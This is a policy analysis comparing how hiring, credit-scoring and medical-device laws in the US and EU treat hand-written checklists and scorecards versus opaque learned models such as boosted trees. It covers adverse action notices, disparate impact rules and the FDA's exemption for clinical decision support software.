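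Enforcement will probably be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give the employer 60 days to fix the problem first. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

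California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, are broader still. They define an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or helps a person make one, whether it uses machine learning, statistics or some other algorithm. Employers must keep the related records for four years. In a discrimination case, evidence that the employer tested the tool for bias, or failed to, is relevant to both the claim and the defence. The employer therefore has the same reason to test the checklist as the model, though the checklist has fewer things to test. Separate California rules on automated decisions under the state's privacy law also start on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes their thresholds as vastly different from Colorado's.

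### What a rejected applicant has to prove

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, applies to both tools. As with the lending software, a checklist line that explicitly deducts points from women would be enough to prove disparate treatment. The federal case against iTutorGroup, brought under a separate age discrimination statute, involved a similarly explicit rule. If the ranking model instead learned to mark down proxies for sex, such as career gaps or the names of women's colleges, a plaintiff would usually have to rely on disparate impact, the theory applicants are using in Mobley v. Workday.

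Title VII also lets a plaintiff win compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, up to $300,000 per person against the largest employers. In a disparate impact case, the court can order back pay and changes to the hiring process. The explicit line therefore makes a violation more expensive as well as easier to prove.

Most checklists have no such line, and for them the comparison is closer. The penalty for career gaps is neutral on its face, so it too would normally lead to a disparate impact claim. A plaintiff usually has to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, which is easy with a checklist and hard with several hundred interacting features. Congress partly dealt with this in 1991 by allowing courts to treat a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. The employer must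 then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Opacity may hurt the defence once a case gets this far, because the buyer of a ranking model depends on the vendor's statistics and may struggle to justify a feature it can't name, whereas a recruiter can explain why a licence matters for the job.

The federal government will now likely bring fewer such cases. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Title VII has expressly included disparate impact since 1991. Disparate impact therefore has a firmer legal basis in hiring than in lending, where the credit regulator changed the rule in 2026. Applicants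 can still sue, and state laws remain, but a rejected applicant has no subpoena power before filing a lawsuit and no figures on who else the tool rejected.

The order therefore helps employers with a learned proxy more than those with an explicit line. If the chance of proof stays at 0.30 for the explicit line but falls from 0.10 to 0.04 for the proxy, the model's advantage in exposure grows from $2 million to $2.6 million, using the invented figures from the lending example. For an employer whose checklist is sound, withdrawing federal enforcement lowers the risk of both tools and gives no particular reason to switch.

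Texas has written the same preference into an AI statute. Since January 2026, the act has prohibited developing or deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, and disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. The act defines AI by inference, much as the EU does, so it covers the ranking model but probably not the checklist. An employer whose model has learned a proxy for a protected class faces little risk under the act unless there is written evidence that someone wanted the proxy. The older Texas law on employment discrimination still covers both tools and allows disparate impact claims.

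By contrast, Illinois's amended Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, requires employers to notify people when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibits discriminatory use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The prohibition covers discriminatory effects as well as intent. The Illinois definition of AI also depends on inference, so these provisions add duties for employers that use the model but not for those that use the checklist, which is still covered by the rest of the state's discrimination law.

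Colorado's new law leaves existing discrimination claims intact, and using automated technology is no defence to them. It also divides liability between the employer and the developer according to fault, and voids contracts that would shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other. An employer that buys the ranking model may therefore share liability with its vendor, whereas an employer that writes its own checklist has no vendor to share it with.

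### Which tool bears more

| Law | Checklist | Ranking model | Bears more |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Probably outside | Yearly audit, publication, notice | Model, though enforcement has been weak |
| EU AI Act | Outside | High-risk duties | Model, by a wide margin once the duties apply |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Inside, unless in an exempt spreadsheet | Inside | Model, because it is harder to explain |
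| California employment regulations | Inside | Inside | About equal |
| Illinois AI provisions | Probably outside | Notice, ban on discriminatory effects | Model |
| Texas AI act | Probably outside | Ban on intentional discrimination | Model, but only slightly |
| Title VII, explicit protected trait in the checklist, learned proxy in the model | Disparate treatment | Usually disparate impact | Checklist |
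| Title VII, neutral criteria with unequal results | Disparate impact | Disparate impact | Unclear |

The AI-specific laws mostly put their duties on the learned tool, and none puts more on the checklist. This favours the legible choice here, although New York and the EU Act exempt employers who write the weights by hand, whether or not anyone can understand the resulting tool. Ordinary discrimination law creates the incentive to choose the opaque tool, which is strongest for an employer whose written criteria would look bad in court.

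One set of rules may outlast the other. A December 2025 federal order, which Herbosch cites, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. If such challenges succeed, employers will have fewer legal reasons to prefer the checklist, but an explicit criterion will be just as easy to prove.

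## Credit scoring rules compared: reasons for refusal, validation and discrimination

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a $5,000 personal loan. If the lender uses the points table, she scored 46 and needed 60. If it uses boosted trees with 500 variables, the model put her chance of repaying at 81% and the lender required 85%. In both cases, American law entitles her to know the reasons, a right that most rejected job applicants don't have.

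### What the refusal letter must contain

A letter refusing credit is called an adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender's statement of reasons must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score or failed the lender's internal standards is not enough, according to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must include a principal reason even if it looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car.

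The lender only has to name each factor, though. In a letter based on the points table, it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short, and it needn't disclose any weights.

The commentary describes two ways of choosing the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each line with an average, taken either from applicants who only just passed or from all applicants. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the table has four lines. These figures are invented:

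| Line | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 6 | 12 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| Missed payments | 18 | 20 | 2 | 28 | 10 |
| Card use | 10 | 17 | 7 | 18 | 8 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 12 | 0 | 13 | 1 |

If the lender lists two reasons, comparing the applicant with those who narrowly passed gives card use and time in job, while comparing the applicant with all applicants gives missed payments and card use. The commentary allows either method, so even a points table doesn't produce a single correct set of reasons. But the lender can do the subtraction in a spreadsheet, and an examiner can repeat it.

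Boosted trees have no lines to subtract, because the effect of one variable depends on the others. Suppose the model would give an applicant with a good file a 95% chance of repaying. Heavy card use and a short time in the job together take off 8 points, although neither does any harm alone. Missed payments take off another 6 whatever else is in the file, which leaves 81%. To write the letter, the lender needs a post-hoc explanation that divides the 14 points among the three variables, and there are several reasonable ways to do it:

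| Attribution method | Card use | Time in job | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one variable at a time in her file | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Spoil one variable at a time in the good file | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley values, which average over every order of spoiling them | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Missed payments are the least important reason by one method, the only reason by another and the most important by the third, though all three calculations are correct. The commentary also allows any method whose results are substantially similar to the two comparisons with averages, but those comparisons need separate points for each factor, which the trees don't produce. The lender would have to argue that its method is similar enough, choose the good file, translate 500 variables into phrases a customer can understand, and check all of this each time it refits the model.

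That work is why the duty is easier to meet with a legible design. It can be just as easy to meet with a learned model if the model is additive, like the simplest explainable boosting machines, because the lender can compare the variables' contributions much as it would compare points. The duty gives a lender no reason to prefer hand-written weights to fitted ones.

A careless lender may not notice the difference in cost, because it can buy an explanation tool, never test it and still send refusal letters that look normal. Applicants have no way to check these letters, and a lender with several defensible explanation methods can pick the one that gives the least awkward results.

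A lender that buys a credit score from someone else must still give reasons for a refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind a credit score they used, but the commentary says that this disclosure does not satisfy the requirement to give reasons. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.

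### The circulars on complex algorithms

In 2022 the CFPB said in Circular 2022-03 that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if a black-box model made those reasons hard to identify.

Circular 2023-03 then dealt with lenders that ticked the nearest item on the regulator's sample form. The CFPB said when announcing it that the law does not allow "check-the-box exercises" that fail to tell people accurately why they were refused. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of their spending would probably have to describe the behaviour, since "purchasing history" would be too general. The circular, which Compliance Alliance reproduces in part, treats overly broad or vague reasons as a violation. This mattered most for models that use data from outside the usual credit file, which the sample form was not designed for.

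The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. It withdrew dozens of other documents at the same time, and NCLC (2025), a consumer-law group, found no criticism of any particular one in the notice. The bureau objected in general to guidance issued outside formal regulations, and said it did not intend to prioritise enforcing the withdrawn documents while it reviewed them.

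The statute, Regulation B and the official commentary all still require specific and accurate reasons, and the bureau did not change the section on adverse action notices when it amended the regulation in 2026. A lender that sends vague letters because it can't interpret its own model is still breaking the law, but it now has less to fear from the federal regulator. Weaker enforcement mostly helps lenders with opaque models, because a lender with a points table could already comply at almost no cost.

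### Age in fitted and hand-written systems

Regulation B has long treated statistical scoring systems differently from human judgment. The Federal Reserve (2010) listed four conditions for what it called a validated system. Developers must base the system on data comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy people from a reasonable period, build it to assess credit risk for a legitimate business purpose, develop and validate it with accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically by the same standards.

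Any system that fails these conditions counts as judgmental, even if it awards points and a computer adds them up. If credit officers chose the weights in a meeting, the resulting table is in the same legal class as a loan officer's personal judgment. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that lenders may legally use a judgmental system. The distinction matters only if the lender wants to consider age.

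A validated system can use age as a predictor, provided that age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. In a judgmental system, age can matter only through some other element of creditworthiness, such as whether an applicant's income will last as long as the loan. A points table that deducts five points from applicants under 25 is therefore unlawful if credit officers added the deduction because young borrowers struck them as careless, but an identical table is lawful if an analyst fitted the deduction to repayment records and keeps revalidating it.

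This reverses the preference for hand-written rules in New York City's hiring law and the EU's AI Act. It also complicates the idea that explicit criteria are always the dangerous ones, because here a lender can openly use a protected trait other than race or sex if it has the statistics to support it. A ten-line scorecard can qualify as easily as boosted trees and takes less effort to revalidate, so the preference for fitted systems doesn't reward opacity.

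### What bank examiners expect of a model

Banks also have reason to care about complexity because examiners look at how they manage the risk that a model is wrong. The three federal bank regulators replaced the main guidance, which dated from 2011, on 17 April 2026. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes that use no such theory.

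The hand-written points table therefore probably falls outside the guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks may now be able to drop simple rule-based systems from their model inventories, the internal lists that determine which tools get full validation. A fitted ten-line scorecard is harder to classify. It applies statistical theory, but a bank could argue that ten lines of addition are not complex. Boosted trees are clearly covered, and the guidance treats complexity as a source of risk that calls for more rigorous testing.

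The guidance accepts that validators can't always judge a model by its theoretical construction. For some models, it describes interpretability measures or comparisons with other models as more practical. A bank can also use a vendor's model without receiving the code, but it must still understand the design and monitor the results.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that used a large language model to read loan applications would have to rely on its general risk controls. It would not be covered by the specific guidance for boosted trees, even though its model would be harder to trace. The regulators don't present this as an exemption from scrutiny, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask banks how they use such systems. For now, though, the most explicit expectations apply to models of intermediate legibility.

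The new guidance is less demanding. It is expected to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it. Examiners can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. The guidance still makes a simple table cheaper to run than boosted trees, but by less than before.

### Disparate impact leaves Regulation B

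On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published the rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Since 1977 the regulation had said that Congress intended an "effects test", borrowed from employment law, to apply to credit. The replacement text, which NCLC quotes, says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for one. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion that works as a proxy for a protected trait can still be illegal, but only if someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis.

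| Criterion | Under the old regulation | Under the new one |
|---|---|---|
| A line that deducts points for being a woman | Disparate treatment | Disparate treatment |
| A hand-written line on postcode that excludes more Black applicants | Disparate impact, or disparate treatment if that was the purpose | Unlawful only if that was the purpose |
| A stand-in for race that boosted trees found in the data | Usually disparate impact | Unlawful only with proof of intent |

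The explicit line is just as exposed as before, while both neutral criteria are safer. The learned proxy gains the most, because people who write a postcode rule tend to discuss it, and their emails may show whether race was the reason. When a fitting procedure combines forty variables, there may be no such discussion. But a lender whose emails show a sound business reason for the postcode line is well protected and has little to gain from switching to trees.

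Internal testing could supply the missing proof. Suppose an analyst reports that the trees' inputs in effect combine into a proxy for race, and the lender keeps using the trees. A plaintiff could argue that the lender now applies the proxy intentionally. The lender would answer that it keeps the model because the model predicts well. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has required proof that officials acted because of the harm to a group, not just that they knew about it. A cautious lawyer might still advise against commissioning the report, although federal law keeps the results of some voluntary self-tests privileged.

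A few early signs suggest that lenders are responding to the rule. The companies suing over it include BLDS, which analyses lending data for discrimination, and SolasAI, whose software detects and reduces bias in credit models. Both claim to have lost work as lenders adjusted, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). They have an interest in the case, and less testing does not mean that lenders have switched to opaque models. But a lender that stops testing its tree-based models loses the best way to find out what they have learned.

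Lawyers who advise the industry expect some effect on design too. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) welcomed the rule partly because lenders could "deploy advanced models with greater confidence". But some of the companies most likely to use such models had asked the bureau to keep disparate impact liability. The Innovation Council, whose members include the lender Upstart and the payments company Block, told the bureau that this liability promoted a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination". A company that expects its learned model to approve more minority applicants than a conventional score would has good reason to want courts to look at results.

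### The argument over the rule

The bureau relied mainly on the wording of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) reports that the bureau concluded this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action. The bureau considered the wording so clear that the statute's purpose was irrelevant. It also argued that the old test might deter lenders from policies that would expand access to credit, and might push them to balance approvals by race, which could be unconstitutional.

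In its complaint, the National Fair Housing Alliance replies that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 decision that established disparate impact in employment law. The Senate committee cited *Griggs* when Congress extended the credit statute in 1976. Bills to limit the statute to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. The Alliance also objects that the bureau gave no example of a beneficial policy that the old test had deterred, or of any lender in five decades that had balanced approvals by race. It points to ordinary changes that lenders made because of the test, such as in how they treated non-taxable income and criminal records.

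Another objection, which came partly from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce, was that regulators might treat a lender's attempt to reduce a disparity as disparate treatment in its own right. A lender that found a problem line in its points table might then hesitate to remove it, since the record would show that race had prompted the change. The same worry applies to retraining the trees, but a lender doesn't have to explain the retraining if nobody has measured the disparity.

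The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the rule, according to Orrick (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May in the federal district court in Washington. They didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. Written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the plaintiffs may well lose there. Borrowers can still argue in their own lawsuits that the statute covers disparate impact. Judges no longer have to defer to the bureau's reading of the statute, but they may agree with it.

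### Where lenders still answer for results

The effect of the change depends heavily on the type of loan. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and other credit secured on a home. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but that can't overturn the decision. A mortgage lender whose model has learned a proxy therefore has much the same legal problem as before, except that the CFPB is less likely to raise it.

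Federal law provides no such backstop for credit cards, car loans or unsecured personal loans like the one in the example. State law covers some of the gap. New Jersey has adopted detailed disparate-impact regulations that apply to lending, and Consumer Finance Monitor also lists Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois as states where officials can pursue discriminatory effects. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that the state's law still applies. Massachusetts has used its law in a settlement with the student lender Earnest.

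A national lender that wants a single model for every state will probably keep testing to the strictest state's standard. A lender that operates only where state law requires proof of intent has much less reason to do so. That lender should also benefit most from opacity under the new rule, so comparing the two kinds of lender would be a good test of whether the incentive affects design. The rule has been in force for less than five months, which is hardly long enough for a bank to replace a credit model.

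### Europe: the score as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Until 2023, credit agencies could argue that they made no such decisions, because they only calculated scores and banks decided how to use them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (Case C-634/21, 2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection, according to the reasoning quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The bank makes the final decision but usually can't explain the score, while the agency could explain it but would not be responsible for a decision.

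The ruling covers automated points tables as well as boosted trees. It also covers the credit agency that built the score, whereas American fair-lending law, as Black and colleagues noted, leaves out vendors of credit scores. But whether the agency is covered depends on how the bank uses the score. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relies heavily on that description. If a bank has a written rule to refuse everyone below a certain score, the agency's responsibility is easy to prove. If its staff weigh the score against other information without recording how, the agency has a better chance of staying outside Article 22. The incentive to be vague then applies to the bank's procedure, even if the score is legible.

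A second case, C-203/22, settled what the agency has to explain. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far changes in the personal data used would have changed the result.

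This is easier to meet with an opaque model than the American duty is. In the loan example, someone can change the applicant's card use, run the trees again and see her chance of repaying rise from 81% to 89%, above the 85% she needed. They don't have to divide the original shortfall among the variables or read any of the trees. The points table would still let her work out every other route to approval herself, but the difference in effort is small for a single explanation.

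Dun & Bradstreet had claimed trade secrecy. Austrian law generally allowed companies to withhold information on that ground, but the Court ruled out a blanket exception. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. A single complaint can therefore end the protection of a secret points table, but it does much less to make boosted trees understandable.

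Germany has responded to the SCHUFA ruling by adding section 37a to its Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG). Parliament passed the section as part of a consumer credit law, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), which was published in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 18 May 2026. The section applies from November. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), it is the country's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring. It sets requirements for how transparent and understandable scores must be and for the data used to calculate them. People still enforce their individual rights through the GDPR.

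The limits on data were among the most disputed parts of the draft. The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected in February that it banned the use of address data without exception. Addresses are a common proxy for ethnicity or income, and an authority can check compliance with such a ban from the list of inputs, whether the model is a points table or a set of decision trees. But the trees can still reconstruct much of the same information from other variables.

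SCHUFA has replaced its old score with a redesigned one, and vzbv has collected complaints about the new score from people who couldn't find out why their rating had fallen. The federation also wants lawmakers to make sure that section 37a covers every external credit score.

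## Medical software rules compared: when explaining the basis avoids device regulation

A doctor wants to know how likely a patient with high blood pressure is to have a heart attack in the next ten years, and how to treat him. Three kinds of software could help. A treatment recommender compares his blood pressure, age and other conditions with a published guideline and lists the treatments that fit. A learned risk model, made of boosted trees, estimates his chance of a heart attack from 60 items in his medical record. A general-purpose chatbot will answer both questions.

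The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker often needs the agency's clearance before selling the software, and has to follow quality and reporting rules afterwards. All three of the doctor's tools can avoid device regulation, and their legibility matters less to this than the wording of the law suggests.

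### Four criteria for leaving the device definition

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
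3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The recommender meets all four criteria if it shows the doctor which parts of the guideline it applied. The boosted trees seem likely to fail the fourth, since no doctor can read them. If the "basis" of a recommendation means the rule that produced it, a vendor can avoid device regulation by choosing a legible design. That would be a larger reward for legibility than any in American hiring or credit law.

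### What the doctor has to be able to review

The FDA reads the fourth criterion more loosely in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This guidance replaced a 2022 version on 6 January, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and the FDA reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The FDA recommends that vendors state the software's purpose and intended users, list its inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. That description should cover the general approach, the data and the results of validation studies.

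The FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" as an example of a general approach. The summary of the approach "could include, for example, the logic or methods relied upon", so describing the logic is optional. The 2022 version had asked for a summary of the logic or methods. The FDA wants this background information even if the software is complex or proprietary, which suggests that such software can sometimes avoid device regulation.

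For each patient, the FDA also expects the software to point out missing or unexpected data, and it says that understanding how the logic applied to that patient will help the doctor understand the recommendation. In one of its examples, a model trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The model fails the fourth criterion because the vendor doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, leaves out details of the development and validation data, and doesn't tell the doctor which key variables influenced the recommendation. The vendor could fix all three problems without making the model itself more legible.

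Two other examples are programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank FDA-approved treatments, one for cancer and one for depression. They differ almost entirely in the information they give the doctor. The cancer program is not a device, because it provides the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device.

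An opaque model can therefore probably meet the fourth criterion through documentation. The vendor of the heart model would have to list the 60 inputs, describe the patients in the training data, report how well the model works for different groups, and show which variables most influenced each estimate. Those variables would be identified by a post-hoc explanation, so they would depend on the explanation method used, as the reasons in a credit refusal letter do. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but doctors can easily understand an explanation that misdescribes the model.

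The recommender's vendor has much less to do. It can name the guideline and show which patient facts matched which passage, and the doctor can look the passage up. So the fourth criterion favours legible designs, but mainly by making the exemption easier to obtain.

An opaque model's exemption is also less secure. The guidance isn't binding, and a court or a later FDA could decide that a doctor who sees only a list of influential variables can't really review the basis of the estimate. The recommender would still be exempt under that reading. Until then, vendors judge for themselves whether they qualify, and those that conclude they do don't have to file anything with the agency. Customers and competitors can, however, notice missing documentation fairly easily, whether or not the model is opaque.

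### Why inputs and urgency matter more

The heart model has a separate problem with the third criterion, because it produces one specific estimate instead of a list of options. The FDA treats a specific output or directive as failing that criterion. Since January, however, the agency has said it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its first example is a program that predicts heart risk. Such a program is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without an act of Congress.

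The guidance then changes one feature of the heart program at a time. The table adds some simpler programs from the same document.

| Program | Position under the guidance | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Device, but the FDA will not enforce the rules | One appropriate output, routine inputs |
| Same program, with added genetic data of no established relevance | Device under active oversight | Input |
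| Same program, predicting a heart problem within 24 hours | Device under active oversight | Urgency |
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis | Routine laboratory result |
| Checks a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes for low blood sugar | Device under active oversight | Repeated readings, urgency |
| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient with diabetes | Device under active oversight | User, urgency |

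In the three heart examples, the FDA specifies the inputs and the time horizon but not the method of calculation. A points table that a doctor could add up in her head would be under active oversight if it made predictions for the next 24 hours. Boosted trees that used the four routine inputs to make predictions for a longer period could avoid that oversight if the vendor documented them well.

The potassium and glucose programs could each be a single line of code that compares a number with a threshold. The FDA treats one laboratory result as medical information but frequent readings from a sensor as a pattern, so the glucose program fails the first criterion however simple it is. The insulin calculator only does arithmetic, but it fails the third criterion because it advises a patient.

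The FDA considers urgency because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It argues that a clinician in a hurry has no time to consider other information. This is plausible for a long explanation, but less so for a short rule. Another of the FDA's examples is a tool that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug. A doctor might check a score like that in seconds, but the guidance makes no allowance for how quickly someone can check a rule. Keeping an emergency tool simple therefore doesn't help its maker meet the fourth criterion.

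The limits on inputs probably do more to restrain opaque models. The second criterion requires well-understood and accepted sources to support each input's relevance to patient care. A learned model can find useful predictors that no guideline mentions, such as the hour a doctor ordered a test. The vendor of the heart model has to defend all 60 inputs, and any it can't defend threatens the exemption. A points table with six familiar inputs has few such problems, but boosted trees with the same six would have no more. The criterion therefore rewards short lists of inputs, and readable rules only indirectly.

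### The chatbot that isn't meant for medicine

A general-purpose chatbot would have trouble meeting several of these criteria. It writes free text, it may answer an urgent question as readily as a routine one, and a doctor can't see which parts of its training data influenced the reply. But the four criteria only matter for software that would otherwise be a device, and that depends on the maker's intended use. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review, explains that applications built on language models can fall outside device regulation if their developers didn't design them for medical purposes, and that people use such unregulated applications in medicine.

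In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether instructions could keep language models within the exemption. They told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to comply with the FDA's criteria, then asked for help with a range of clinical scenarios. Both readily gave the kind of decision support that would make dedicated software a device. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any language model for clinical decision support. Both models are now old, so the study is poor evidence of how often current chatbots would do the same. It shows, however, that an instruction not to act like a device may have little effect on the advice the software gives a doctor.

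The difference in regulation is even greater for software that patients use themselves. An insulin calculator sold to people with diabetes is a medical device, even if its formula is simple. A chatbot can suggest a dose to the same person, and its developer can say it isn't intended for that. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose models carry warnings against clinical use while the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions.

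The chatbot falls outside the rules because it isn't sold for a medical purpose, not because it is opaque. Excel can also calculate an insulin dose, and Microsoft doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. A disclaimer doesn't fully protect a developer, because the FDA can infer intended use from advertising and other evidence. If the chatbot's developer sold a version to hospitals for choosing treatments, that version would have a medical purpose and would face the same four criteria as the heart model. But the law still gives developers a reason to sell general products rather than narrow ones, and the most capable general products happen to be opaque.

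The FDA has started to consider rules for generative AI in devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. Neither factor measures legibility. The Chamber also asked the agency to keep software that isn't legally a device out of the framework, which would leave the regulatory status of general-purpose chatbots unchanged.

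RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. In October, American and British regulators were still discussing what suitable frameworks might look like, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### Building software that is a device

If the FDA does regulate both the recommender and the heart model, perhaps because their makers want them used in emergencies, both makers would probably follow IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical software. Under this standard, a manufacturer writes down what the software must do, divides the software into parts, and links the requirements to the tests that check them. The manufacturer needs more documentation when a failure could cause more harm. If a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the manufacturer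 needs a detailed design for every unit, which is the standard's term for the smallest parts.

This may mean more work for the maker of the legible tool. If the recommender has 300 if-then rules in 40 units, its maker might write 300 requirements and at least as many tests. When the guideline changes, the maker has to find and retest every affected rule. The heart model's maker could document the program that runs the trees as a handful of units and store the trees in a data file. The file would contain thousands of branches, none with its own requirement. A single requirement might cover them all, such as that the model must identify at least 85% of the patients who later had a heart attack.

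The standard doesn't require a review of every line, and the manufacturer decides how finely to divide its software. The recommender's maker could also keep the 300 rules in a table and document the short program that reads it. Most of the extra work would then be checking the table against the guideline, which is worth doing anyway.

The heart model's maker has to replace that check with statistical validation, which can be expensive. To test the 85% requirement, it needs the records of many patients whom doctors have followed for years, including enough from each group the model will serve. If it retrains the model, it has to test again. The recommender's maker can rely on the clinical trials behind the guideline, but still has to show that the software works. The learned tool could be cheaper overall if the guideline is large and the model is built from existing records. In most other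 cases, the clinical data probably costs more than the maker would save on unit documents.

The FDA also now offers less advice on how much clinical evidence is enough. It withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. Its decision-support guidance of 29 January still refers to the withdrawn document.

Regulators add some duties for systems that change. According to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, European and British rules require makers to assess and validate updates in a structured way. The FDA lets the maker of an AI-enabled device agree in advance on a range of permitted updates, through a predetermined change control plan. Writing the plan is extra work, but it can mean the maker doesn't have to apply again each time it retrains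 the model. In Europe, medical devices that use machine learning can also face the AI Act's high-risk duties, which don't apply to devices that run on hand-written rules.

Once device rules apply, general models are the hardest products to bring into compliance. European law requires a device maker to define, estimate and reduce its product's risks, and to keep monitoring them. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that this approach conflicts with a language model's general capabilities, even when a company has fine-tuned the model for a single medical task. A maker can't easily list everything that could go wrong with a product that will answer almost any question. A company that wants to sell a certified medical product therefore has a strong reason to choose something narrower and easier to describe. It doesn't have that reason if it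 sells the general model without any medical claim.

### Labels for predictive tools in health records

Hospitals often get predictive tools through their electronic health record software, which a different federal office certifies. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) set new certification requirements for decision support in its HTI-1 rule. The resulting labels became known as model cards.

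The required information for conventional decision support already included the developer, funding source, release date and a citation for the medical evidence. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the additions, including the use of demographic data, the tool's intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Predictive tools, which the rule defined by their use of relationships learned from training data, needed 31 items in all, and their developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

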